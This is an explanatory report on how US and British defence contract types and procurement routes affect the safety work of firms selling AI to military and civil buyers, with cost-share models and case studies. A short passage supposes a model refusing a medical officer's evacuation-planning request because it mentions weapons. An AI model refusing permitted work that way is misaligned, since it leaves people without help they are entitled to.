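# How defence contracts shape AI safety in firms that sell to both military and civil customers

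## Who the firms are, what they sell and how governments pay them

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence built on technology that companies sell for both military and civil purposes. A program that recognises objects in images can count lorries in a supermarket's depot or pick out tanks in drone footage, and a language model that drafts letters for an insurer can also summarise intelligence reports. Technology has long moved between military and civil use in both directions. Apple's voice assistant Siri came out of a 2002 US military programme meant to speed up commanders' decisions, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Palantir, now one of the Pentagon's main software suppliers, started from civil technology. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Peter Thiel, a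 co-founder of the payment company PayPal, wondered whether PayPal's fraud-detection software could find terrorists, and he and some colleagues started a company to try it.

Private firms have led AI from an early stage, while researchers are still discovering what it can do. An armed force that wants AI therefore has to buy much of it from companies that have other customers. This sets AI apart from older dual-use technologies such as nuclear energy. The US government built the nuclear bomb first, and private firms came in to run power stations after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws this contrast between AI and nuclear energy.

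The terms on which a government buys affect what firms gain or lose by making their systems safe. A firm has a financial reason to pay for safety work when its share of the cost is smaller than the loss it expects to avoid. Its share depends largely on the contract, while the potential loss depends on who its customers are, which varies a great deal among the firms in this market.

### Two products with a military and a civil form

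Palantir's main product, Foundry, combines a customer's scattered records into one body of data that staff can work with. Gotham, built for defence and intelligence customers, uses AI on the data that Foundry has organised to help officers identify targets and decide which forces and weapons to send, and in what order. Palantir is also the lead contractor on the Maven Smart System, which US forces now use to choose targets. The system grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone and satellite footage. Toh and Ayoub think that Maven's analytics resemble those Palantir sells to companies for managing supply chains. The military version needs features that civil buyers rarely ask for, such as the handling of classified information.

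Military and civil products built on the same technology share its faults. If software that joins records merged two people's files, for example, a civil customer might send an invoice to the wrong address, while a military targeting cell might watch the wrong man. The same few lines of code could fix both products, but the harm and its financial cost would be very different.

A general-purpose language model has even less separation between its civil and military versions. Claude, a family of models from the AI laboratory Anthropic, is a foundation model, meaning one trained on an enormous body of data for general tasks. Civil customers use it to write and program. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the US military has used Claude inside the Maven Smart System to speed up target analysis, produce other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios.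 The military reaches the model through systems that Palantir and Amazon run. In such an arrangement Palantir is the prime contractor, the firm that contracts directly with the government and manages the subcontractors, and the laboratory may have no direct contract with the government.

### Where the money comes from

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, is at one end of the range. It makes fighter aircraft and missiles and has almost no civil business. Using defence procurement data, Toh and Ayoub put its contract revenue at $76 billion in the US government's fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. Nearly all its revenue comes from the US government and its allies, so a failure can lose it a great deal of business with a few very large customers but hardly any in a consumer market.

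Other long-established arms makers have large civil lines. RTX, formerly Raytheon Technologies, came second in the same data with $35 billion, and also sells engines and cockpit equipment to airlines and airliner makers. Boeing sells both airliners and military aircraft. Dubach puts defence at 35.8 per cent of Boeing's 2024 revenue, or $23.9 billion, in an essay on the consolidation of the US defence industry. A strike and slow production held back airliner deliveries that year, so the defence share was probably higher than it would be in a good year.

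Firms outside the United States also sell to both military and civil customers. Diehl Defence, a German missile maker, belongs to a family-owned group that also produces water meters, aircraft cabin equipment and controls for household appliances. In China, Norinco makes tanks and artillery and has civil businesses in vehicles, chemicals and engineering. The Chinese state is both Norinco's owner and its main military customer, so payments between them do not mean quite the same thing as payments under a contract between Lockheed and the Pentagon.

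Anduril, which the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and others founded in 2017, belongs to a newer generation of firms. It sells drones, interceptors and surveillance towers, mainly to governments, and all of them run on its own software, Lattice. Its defence revenue in fiscal 2025 was $912 million. This excludes its contract with US Customs and Border Protection, which has brought in around $861 million over several years for more than 300 towers along the southern border. Anduril is dual-use in a narrower sense than Palantir. It uses cameras, sensors and engineering practices from consumer technology, but the buyers of its software outside defence are mostly other public agencies.

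Palantir earns similar amounts from government and commercial customers. Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $4.48 billion, and TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* attributes $2.4 billion of that, or about 53.7 per cent, to government contracts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025 Palantir's US government revenue grew 66 per cent on the year before, to $570 million, while its US commercial revenue grew 137 per cent, to $507 million. If both rates hold for a few more months, US commercial revenue will overtake US government revenue.

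The AI laboratories depend far less than Lockheed on military sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype military uses of their models, worth up to $800 million in total. For at least the first three, that is small compared with what they earn from subscribers, from businesses that pay to build on their models and, in Google's case, from advertising. Google also has a larger line of military business, a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion to run the Pentagon's cloud computing, which it shares with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. CNAS lists four markets for AI companies (businesses, consumers, governments and their own internal use) and expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers. If so, selling to the military could raise a laboratory's standards, though the Pentagon's recent conduct gives some reason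 to doubt this.

Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's defence revenue in fiscal 2025 at $903 million, while TBR counts $2.4 billion in government income. The figures differ because TBR's covers the calendar year and all government customers, including civil agencies and foreign states, whereas Toh and Ayoub count only US defence contracts in public databases, which omit classified ones. Palantir does so much intelligence work that the omission could be large. Sales through resellers are also hard to trace, because the records do not always name the firm that made the product. A laboratory whose model reaches soldiers inside another company's platform may not be named at all.

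A contract's headline value can be far higher than the amount the government has committed to spend. In 2025 the Army combined 75 agreements with Palantir into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Toh and Ayoub list $71 million as the amount the Army had committed under it at the time of their count.

The newer firms are small but growing fast. Lockheed's contract revenue is still more than eighty times that of either Anduril or Palantir. Between fiscal 2016 and 2025, however, Anduril's defence revenue grew by a median of 143 per cent a year and Palantir's by 54 per cent, which ranks them first and fifth for growth among the hundred contractors with the highest defence revenue in 2025. A median can overstate the growth of a firm with a few slow years. Compounded, Anduril's revenue grew by about 80 per cent a year, from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, and Palantir's by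 about 34 per cent a year, from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025. AI does not explain all the fast growth in the sector, since Diehl Defence ranks second, at 138 per cent, and the construction firms Tutor Perini and Kiewit are also in the top ten.

Investors nonetheless value the newcomers by what they expect governments to buy next. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, and in February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than four of the five largest US arms makers. A firm valued this way has more to lose from a public failure or a delay than its current defence revenue suggests.

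### How governments pay

The main types of contract differ in who pays unexpected costs. Suppose a firm agrees to build a navigation system for an expected $100 million, and extra testing adds $10 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the firm's allowable costs and adds a fee, so it pays for the extra testing. In the common fixed-fee version, the fee stays the same. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the firm pays the extra $10 million. Under an incentive contract, the government and the firm share savings and overruns in a set proportion. If the firm's share is 40 per cent, it pays $4 million and the government pays $6 million.

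Economists can express the difference as one number, the cost share *s*, which is the part of each extra dollar of cost that the firm bears. It is 0 under cost-plus-fixed-fee, 1 under fixed price and 0.4 in the incentive contract just described. A low *s* makes safety work cheap for the firm but does not by itself give it a reason to do any.

Firms write much military AI software at their own expense and then sell governments licences for it. US procurement law can class such software as a commercial item, meaning a product that the law treats as "of a type" sold to the public. The seller of a commercial item does not have to give the government certified data on what it cost to make, on the theory that competition in the open market keeps the price down. The product itself need not be on public sale. Congress widened the definition in the 1990s, and the Pentagon has since applied it to licences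 for the Maven Smart System and to Anduril's autonomous water drones, neither of which a member of the public could order.

Another route is the other transaction agreement, which is often used for prototypes and is exempt from most procurement rules. Congress created it as a pilot scheme in 1989 to attract partners such as universities that did not normally work for the military. The four AI laboratories received their 2025 awards in this form. Payment terms vary between agreements, and the government may pay a fixed sum for each milestone or share the costs.

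Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has ordered his department to buy software by default through other transactions or commercial solutions openings. The openings are a simplified procedure that treats whatever the government buys under it as commercial. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls his methods of buying new technology faster but riskier. Public records still showed little spending through the openings in fiscal 2025. Palantir had the largest share, $27 million, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) gives as 40 per cent of the unclassified total.

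### What "safety" means

"AI safety" can mean several things, and a contract may affect only one of them. Product safety, for example, means that a system works reliably and without unintended harm. A target-recognition program that mistakes a bus for a tank fails on product safety, and so does a hospital chatbot that invents a dose.

Limits on use are contract terms or built-in refusals that bar certain uses of an AI system. They cover what people do with the system, even if it works perfectly. For example, Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude to spy on Americans or in weapons that find and fire on targets without human input.

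Development safety covers a developer's own evaluations and precautions while it trains and releases models, such as testing before release whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Customers see little of this work. CNAS warns that governments find it especially hard to monitor how a company uses its own models internally.

The meanings sometimes overlap. Suppose a model refuses to help a medical officer plan an evacuation because the request mentions weapons. The developer may see this as a usage limit that was too broad, but for the officer the tool has failed. Some disputes between laboratories and armed forces are like this. The rest are disagreements about which uses are acceptable, and better engineering would not settle them.

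A single buyer's demands can improve safety in one of these meanings and worsen it in another, as the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic illustrate. Before a federal agency runs outside software on its networks, it normally has to grant an authority to operate, a formal approval that involves security assessments and continuous monitoring. Palantir sells a service called FedStart that handles this process for other vendors, and Anthropic joined it in 2025, according to TBR. This work should improve product safety by making the software harder to break into and its faults easier to spot.

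Yet in the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026, the same buyer insists on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". When Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions, the Pentagon blacklisted the company from defence contracting as a "supply chain risk". A laboratory that signs on the Pentagon's terms may therefore end up with a better-secured product and weaker limits on its use, but no change in its precautions in training the next model. Even the gain in product safety is uncertain, because Hegseth's strategy ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment" and lets a new Barrier Removal Board waive testing requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

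## How the payment rule changes what a contractor spends on safety

The cost share *s* fits into one formula for a contractor's profit:

profit = target fee + *s* × (target cost − actual cost)

The target cost is what the buyer and the firm expect the work to cost when they sign. The target fee is the profit the firm earns if the work costs exactly that. If the navigation system carries a target fee of $8 million, the extra $10 million of testing leaves the profit unchanged under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The profit falls to $4 million if the firm bears 40 per cent of the extra cost. If the price is fixed at the target cost plus the target fee, the firm loses $2 million.

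### When extra safety work pays

Suppose that halfway through development the firm's engineers propose an unplanned test campaign. It costs *x*, so it lowers the firm's profit by *s* × *x*. It also lowers the probability of a serious failure by Δ*p*.

A failure would cost the firm *V*, its private loss, which includes damages, a worse reputation and lost orders (often the follow-on orders most of all). The firm suffers that loss only if somebody notices the failure and traces it back, which happens with probability *d*, the detection chance. If the failure probability starts at *p*, the firm's expected loss is *p* × *d* × *V* before the test and (*p* − Δ*p*) × *d* × *V* after it. The test therefore saves the firm Δ*p* × *d* × *V* on average, and the firm gains by running it when

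*s* × *x* < Δ*p* × *d* × *V*

These invented numbers illustrate how much the contract matters. The campaign costs $10 million and cuts the risk of failure from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Any failure would certainly come to light, so *d* is 1, and would cost the firm $200 million and society as a whole $1 billion. The campaign therefore saves the firm an expected $6 million (3 per cent of $200 million) and society an expected $30 million.

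| Contract | Cost share (*s*) | What the test costs the firm | Expected loss the firm avoids | Does the firm gain by testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 1 | $10 million | $6 million | No |
| Incentive contract | 0.2 | $2 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | 0 | nothing | $6 million | Yes, if the buyer approves the cost |

The fixed-price firm skips a test that would save society three dollars for every dollar spent. It would run the test if a failure cost it more than about $333 million. A lower chance of detection gives the firm less reason to test. If only three failures in ten came to light, the test would save the firm $1.8 million, and even the firm with a 20 per cent share would skip it.

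A low cost share can also lead to too much testing. The cost-plus firm would run a $100 million campaign with the same small effect on risk, because the buyer pays for all of it, even though the campaign is worth only $30 million to society. The firm with a 20 per cent share would run the campaign only if it cost no more than $30 million. Its limit matches the value to society because, in this example, the firm bears a fifth of the cost of testing and would bear a fifth of the harm from a failure. In general, the cost share that gives the right amount of safety spending is *d* × *V* divided by society's loss.

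The same share, *s*, usually applies to everything else the firm does under the contract. The buyer would like the firm to bear the full cost of its inefficiency on ordinary work, where waste harms no outsiders, so *s* should be 1 there but much lower for safety work. Because a single share cannot be both, a buyer who wants efficiency and adequate safety work has to pay for some safety work separately or require it.

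### Where the condition stops applying

The condition covers only work that the two sides did not foresee. If both sides know at signing that the navigation system needs a $10 million test campaign, a fixed-price bidder adds that amount to its price and the buyer pays it. But once the firm has signed, it can keep the $10 million by not testing, unless the contract requires the tests. A rival that did not plan to run the tests could also have won the contract by quoting $10 million less.

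For this reason buyers write tests into the specification, the part of a contract that sets out what the firm must deliver. A required test binds the firm under any type of contract, provided that the buyer enforces it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes a case where enforcement failed. A company called ESMOR won the contract to run a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, for the US immigration service. It bid far below another private firm, partly because it assumed lower wages for its guards. The contract listed the kinds of worker ESMOR should hire, but the wording was loose enough for it to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the training requirements, and the immigration service did less than it could have to enforce them. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police.

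The buyer can also deliberately waive a requirement. If the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waives a test under a fixed-price contract and nobody renegotiates the price, the supplier keeps the money it would have spent on the test.

Cost-plus has a different weakness. The firm gets the same fixed fee whether its system turns out safe or dangerous, so the fee gives it no reason to make the system safe. The cost-plus firm in the example wanted the test only because a failure would cost it $200 million in other ways, and without that loss it would be indifferent. Some buyers add an award fee for good safety results, but a plain cost-plus-fixed-fee contract does not include one.

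Safety spending also depends on the buyer's approval. A US cost-plus contract normally has an estimated total cost, and the government need not repay spending above it unless an official agrees to raise the estimate. A programme manager who is short of money can therefore turn down a test that would cost the firm nothing. In other cases the firm does bear some of the cost. If a laboratory moves its best evaluators from a commercial model to a military one, the government repays their salaries but does not compensate the laboratory for the delay to the commercial model.

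Incentive contracts often also set a ceiling price, above which the firm pays every extra dollar. A firm with a 20 per cent share pays $2 million towards a $10 million test while it is under the ceiling and the whole $10 million once it is over. Projects far over budget have often had technical trouble, so the firm may lose its reason to test when the project most needs testing.

### Profit calculated from cost

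Even if a low *s* encourages safety work, US law forbids federal agencies to push *s* below zero with cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts, in which the fee rises with the actual cost. At 8 per cent, a $10 million test would add $800,000 to the firm's fee, so *s* would be −0.08 and the firm would earn more from any extra spending, useful or not. The ban was a reaction to contractors who ran up their bills during the First World War. Officials may still calculate a fixed fee as a percentage of the *estimated* cost, up to a legal limit of 15 per cent for research and development and 10 per cent for most other work, but that fee does not rise if the actual cost does.

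The ban applies within one contract, but a firm's costs on one contract can still affect its profit on the next. When the Pentagon negotiates without competition, its officials set a profit objective using "weighted guidelines". These apply percentages, which vary with the risk the firm takes on, mainly to the expected cost of the work. Officials base the expected cost largely on what similar work has cost before. A firm that spends more now, and persuades the buyer that the spending was reasonable, can therefore expect a higher cost estimate and a higher profit next time.

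In the illustration above, running the test would leave the fixed-price firm $4 million worse off. Suppose it runs the test anyway and the buyer accepts the test as a normal part of each later production order. With 8 per cent profit on an extra $10 million of cost, each order would bring the firm $800,000 more, and five orders would make up the loss. Over a long programme, the firm's real cost share can therefore be lower than the contract suggests. But the guidelines have the same effect on spending that does nothing for safety, and they lose most of their effect when rivals can bid for the next order.

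Britain regulates this kind of profit more openly. Under the Defence Reform Act 2014, the price of most large defence contracts awarded without competition is the firm's allowable costs plus a regulated rate of profit on them. Costs are allowable only if they are appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable. A public body, the Single Source Regulations Office, recommends a baseline profit rate each year from the profits of comparable companies. The baseline was a little over 8 per cent in the early 2020s. The government and the firm adjust it for factors such as the risk that costs will differ from the estimate.

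The British rules offer several ways to set the price, so the regulated profit rate alone does not determine the cost share. The supplier bears any overrun under a firm price agreed in advance, and shares it with the ministry under a target cost. An "estimate-based fee" works much like the American fixed fee. But the method that the British rules call cost-plus applies the profit rate to actual costs, a practice Congress banned. A British supplier paid this way would earn roughly £800,000 in extra profit on a £10 million test, so the main check on pointless spending is the official who decides whether a cost was reasonable.

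### Why complex projects favour cost-plus

The choice between contract types also depends on how often the plans will change. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, started from private building contracts in the United States. A buyer who wants a fixed price has to describe the project in detail first, which costs money. Covering every eventuality costs more for a complex project, so the buyer leaves more gaps. When a gap shows up during the work, the two sides have to change the plan. This is easy under a cost-plus contract, because the buyer simply pays for the new work. Under a fixed price they must renegotiate, and the haggling destroys some of the project's value.

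Their argument comes down to comparing two costs, as a simplified version of the model shows in Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*. Cost-plus makes the work itself dearer, because the firm has less reason to economise. A fixed price makes changes dearer. For a given design, cost-plus is the better choice when

chance of a change × value lost in renegotiation > extra cost from weaker incentives

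Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker incentives of a cost-plus contract add $12 million to the bill, and that renegotiating a fixed-price contract after a change would waste $40 million. Cost-plus is then cheaper on average if the chance of a change is above 30 per cent. That chance is probably lower than 30 per cent for a standard warehouse and much higher for a new kind of fighter aircraft.

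Evidence from building contracts fits this fairly well. Bajari and colleagues studied private non-residential building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers negotiated 44 per cent of the contracts and put only 18 per cent out to open competitive bidding. They were more likely to negotiate when the project was complicated, and negotiated work tended to go to larger and more experienced contractors. In the public sector, 97 per cent of building projects went out to competitive bidding. The study covers how buyers chose a builder, and it links that choice to payment because the industry usually pairs negotiation with cost-plus contracts and bidding with fixed prices. On large public infrastructure projects, however, negotiated contracts have not clearly led to less renegotiation.

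Contract changes can be expensive even on routine work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that adapting highway paving contracts cost about a tenth of the winning bid.

In this theory, a safety hazard that engineers find halfway through a project is one more change to the plan. Under a cost-plus contract they can deal with it at once, while under a fixed price the firm may first argue about whether the original contract already covered the work.

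Military AI looks like the sort of project that Bajari and Tadelis had in mind, at least in how often it changes. Officers often discover what they need from a system only by using it, and laboratories replace their models every few months, sometimes introducing new faults. But the theory assumes that the buyer commissions something made to order. An AI laboratory has usually paid to train its model before the military signs a contract, and it trained the model for all of its customers, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of the training cost to charge to one Pentagon contract. Cost-plus also requires accounting that the government can audit, which many commercial firms do not have. The argument for cost-plus is therefore stronger for custom work, such as fitting a model into a classified targeting system and testing it there, than for a licence to use the model.

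### Quality that nobody can write down

Hart and colleagues studied a different danger, that a private supplier will save money in ways the contract does not forbid. In their model, the manager of a service can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality somewhat, or into improving quality. The contract cannot specify either kind of effort in advance. A private owner can cut costs without asking and keep all the savings, but has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement. Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally.

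The owner therefore cuts costs more, and improves quality less, than society would want. The owner keeps cutting until another dollar of effort saves only one more dollar. Society would want the cuts to stop earlier, when the saving from another dollar of effort, minus the value of the lost quality, is one dollar. The owner also gets only half the benefit of each quality improvement, and so stops when another dollar of effort would still produce two dollars of benefit. A government employee has even less reason to improve anything, but also less reason to cut corners.

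Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut saves at least as much as the harm it causes. They mention the opposite case, such as a contractor who fails to train prison guards, but leave it out of their model. Cuts to safety work can easily fall into that case. In the illustration above, the firm that skips the test saves $10 million and exposes society to $30 million of expected harm. The problem Hart and colleagues describe is therefore likely to be worse for safety than for the ordinary kinds of quality in their model.

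They considered weapons procurement a straightforward case for private supply, because the government can require that a weapon meet "well-specified performance requirements" and because innovation matters so much. This is reasonable for a missile, whose range and accuracy engineers can measure on a test site, but it works less well for AI. For example, a buyer can demand that an image-recognition program identify tanks correctly in 95 per cent of a fixed set of pictures, but conditions in combat will differ from those pictures. Snow, smoke or a cheap decoy may cause mistakes that no one thought to test for. With a general-purpose language model, the buyer cannot even list the requests that soldiers will make, let alone specify a good answer to each.

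A buyer can still specify some of the work in the contract, if not the result. It might require a certain number of hours of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave, or access to the model for government evaluators. These requirements are useful, but like ESMOR's duty to train its guards, they can be met badly, so somebody has to check. Hart and colleagues expect competition to protect quality in schools, where parents can see what they are getting and leave, but much less in health care, where patients often cannot tell that a hospital has skimped. Buyers of AI are probably more like the patients, so competition is likely to protect them less.

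Their model assumes that outsiders cannot verify the supplier's costs, so it does not cover cost-plus contracts. They do point to American hospitals, which moved from cost-plus payment to fixed fees for each service. Cost-plus had been extremely expensive, and fixed fees increased concern about the quality of care. The profit formula implies the same trade-off, although the hospitals' history is only suggestive and does not test it.

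### What studies of real contracts have found

No study has compared the safety of similar AI systems bought under different types of contract. The closest evidence is about price, delay and extra cost, mostly for far simpler purchases.

The largest body of data on the military comes from Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026). *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* covers roughly 86,000 US defence contracts, each worth between $10,000 and $40,000, which almost 30,000 firms won from 2015 to 2019. All had fixed prices, and the lowest acceptable quote nearly always won. With some exceptions, federal rules required officials to advertise a contract on a public website if they expected it to exceed $25,000, but let them choose below that figure. Contracts just above and just below the threshold should be otherwise similar, so a sudden jump in results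 there is good evidence of the effect of advertising. Officials advertised about 30 per cent of contracts just below the threshold and 50 per cent just above it.

Advertising brought in about 60 per cent more bids and lowered the price by an average of 6 per cent. But Carril and colleagues estimate that it also raised the chance of a cost overrun by 7 per cent and the chance of a delay by 8 per cent. Nearly all of these increases came from the most complex quarter of purchases, which included medical services and running buildings. For simple goods like fuel and lumber, competition lowered the price and did no detectable harm.

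They then asked whether the same firms were doing worse work under pressure or different firms were winning the contracts. Among firms with several contracts, advertising raised the share of contracts with overruns by 7.6 percentage points. When they compared each firm only with itself, the increase fell to 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So most of the increase came from newcomers who bid low and performed badly. They estimate that advertising nearly all the simple purchases and few of the complex ones would save the Pentagon $104 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of the cost.

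These results show that when a complex contract has a fixed price and is awarded by open contest, the buyer can end up with a supplier who is less able to do the work. A careful AI firm that includes thorough testing in its quote would face the same disadvantage against a careless one. The results do not show that fixed prices are bad for safety, because every contract in the sample had a fixed price, none involved research or a major weapon, and a delay in a cleaning contract does not indicate a safety problem.

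Road building offers evidence on what happens when a firm has to pay for the harm it causes. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) used daily reports from highway projects in Minnesota. Roadworks delay drivers, but the builder pays nothing for this unless the contract requires it. Minnesota gave each project a deadline and a fixed penalty for every working day beyond it. In response, many builders finished exactly on the deadline, and builders worked faster after a setback, though the state often waived the penalties once drivers could use the road safely.

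Lewis and Bajari estimated what it cost builders to speed up and then simulated other rules. Compared with no time incentive, the existing deadlines and penalties were worth about $26,000 to society on a $1.2 million contract. A charge for every day of work, set at a tenth of the cost of the traffic delays, would have been worth $267,000. It would have added little risk for the builders, since the standard deviation of their payments would have been about $12,000.

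The daily charge raises the firm's private loss, and the simulation suggests that charging a firm for even a small share of the harm can change its behaviour a great deal. But delay is easier to charge for than rare failures, because it happens on every project and anyone can count the days. If the firm in the illustration had to pay a tenth of society's $1 billion loss on top of its own $200 million, the test would save it $9 million in expected losses. That is slightly less than the $10 million the test costs, so under a fixed price the firm still wouldn't run it.

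Lewis and Bajari also had to assume that builders did not hurry by doing poorer work. Their earlier research on Californian highways gives this some support, since it found no difference in the number of quality violations between contracts that rewarded speed and those that did not. An engineer inspects the materials and the finished road, and the builder posts a bond that the state can claim against. The worry that Hart and colleagues raised seems manageable where inspectors know what to look for, but inspectors of AI systems do not yet know this.

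Boeing's KC-46 tanker is closer to the systems this report covers, though it is a single case and AI is not central to it. In 2011 the US Air Force hired Boeing to turn its 767 airliner into an aircraft that refuels others in flight. The fixed-price incentive contract for development had a target price of $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.9 billion, and Boeing had to pay any costs above the ceiling. By 2023 it had recorded more than $7 billion in losses on the whole programme, including production.

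Some of that money went on safety. In 2014 Boeing found that some of the backup wiring ran too close to the wiring it backed up, so one accident could have cut both. The specification required them to be apart, and Boeing rewired the aircraft at its own expense. Because Boeing bore the whole cost, the condition above would have given it little reason to do the work if it had been optional.

The tanker's cameras turned out less well. The crew member who steers the refuelling boom watches it on a screen instead of through a window, and in some light the picture made distances so hard to judge that the boom could scrape the other aircraft. The Air Force began accepting tankers in January 2019 without a fix, but held back up to $28 million on each one. Boeing agreed in 2020 to design a replacement at its own cost, and the replacement is years late. It is impossible to say how much of the delay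 comes from difficult engineering and how much from Boeing earning nothing more by hurrying. The boom was also too stiff for the slow A-10 attack aircraft to push against. Boeing had built it to the specification, so the Air Force paid for the change.

Boeing has also lost heavily on fixed-price contracts for a training jet and two new presidential aircraft. In 2023 its finance chief told investors the company did not intend to sign any more fixed-price development contracts. In 2025 the Air Force awarded Boeing the contract to develop the F-47 fighter on a cost-plus basis. If experienced firms avoid fixed-price development, more of the remaining bidders will be firms that have underestimated the work, much like the low bidders in the Pentagon's small purchases.

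## Buying AI as a commercial product or a prototype

The Pentagon buys much of the best-known military AI on quite different terms from the F-47. It buys Maven licences and Anduril's underwater drones as commercial items, for which federal procurement rules do not allow cost-plus contracts. Officials normally agree a fixed price, so the seller bears the full cost of any extra testing and *s* is 1. Toh and Ayoub estimate that the AI contracts the Pentagon has treated as commercial add up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

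A seller on these terms can recover its testing costs only through the price. Palantir can recover some of them from businesses, because testing code that every customer uses also protects its sales to businesses. But only military buyers need to know how Maven handles a decoy tank, so Palantir has to recover the cost of testing that from them alone.

### What the four AI laboratories agreed to do

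The Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also put extra costs on the firm. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. Its announcement, CDAO (2025), gives each a ceiling of $200 million and calls the policy behind them "commercial-first". HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a public record of Anthropic's award, classes it as a two-year "fixed amount" prototype agreement. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic at signing, or 1 per cent of the ceiling. OpenAI's agreement has the same form, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* dates it to June 2025, a month before the others. The Pentagon had increased its commitment to OpenAI by one dollar by the end of March 2026.

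The journalist Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending, the government's main public spending site, so more money may have moved than the public can see. He found that OpenAI had received more, $3.5 million, from a little-noticed contract to train Cyber Command staff on AI platforms.

A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has made the firms' duties under the four agreements clearer than the payments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. All four firms agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. Calibre Defence's *Anthropic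 awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* adds that Anthropic's prototypes will be versions of its models fine-tuned, or further trained, on defence data. Such a model can behave differently from the one the laboratory tested for its civil customers.

The agreements also set up an exchange of information. The laboratories give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief it on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. In return they can receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. Google is to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four firms join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

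One duty that directly concerns safety requires the laboratories to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what might go wrong with AI. According to the contracts, these exercises are meant to help the Pentagon understand the risks of the next models and features and so avoid strategic surprise. This is advice about future technology and is closer to development safety than to product safety, so a laboratory could do it well and still deliver a prototype that misreads intelligence reports.

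Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasts published so far had little evidence behind them and emphasised risks that suit the laboratories, such as an AI arms race. She also sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products. Her objection is fair, but the laboratories know things about their unreleased models that no outsider could forecast. Their reports would be more useful to the Pentagon if somebody else could check them.

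The evidence of a duty to test the prototypes is weaker. One version of OpenAI's contract lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon say this version was a draft, and they dispute a clause in it about how seldom the models should refuse requests. A government lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, has the same heading about testing, but the government blacked out everything under it, as well as the entire "System Oversight" section.

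OpenAI probably has some duty to test, but outsiders cannot tell what the tests cover, who judges the results or what happens if a model fails. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents for Google and xAI, but this means little so far because the government had not yet released those firms' agreements for classified networks. An official might also have seen no need for a testing clause in the original awards. DefenseScoop reported that some research and experimental contracts do not require testing or risk assessment, and that Khlaaf thought such checks essential in this case.

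When the contract amount is fixed, the price covers the listed duties and the laboratory pays for anything more. A $10 million test campaign would cost five times the $2 million that the Pentagon had visibly committed to Anthropic or OpenAI, so that money would hardly affect the decision to run one. A laboratory would do so to win later military work, to protect its reputation with civil customers, or because its staff thought it right.

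### Who has to disclose costs

In 1962, after a series of revelations that contractors were overcharging the government, Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act. When a contract is above a certain value and too few firms are competing for it to keep the price fair, the law requires the contractor to give the government its cost and pricing data, such as a breakdown of labour costs, invoices for recent comparable sales and catalogue prices. The contractor must also certify that the data are "accurate, complete, and current".

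Suppose the maker of the navigation system asks for $108 million. It gives the government its estimates of engineers' hours, wage rates and suppliers' quotations, and the two sides negotiate from the same figures. After they agree, the firm signs the certificate. If the firm left out a supplier's existing offer of a part for $3 million less, the government can later cut the price by that amount and charge interest. A firm that submits false data may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

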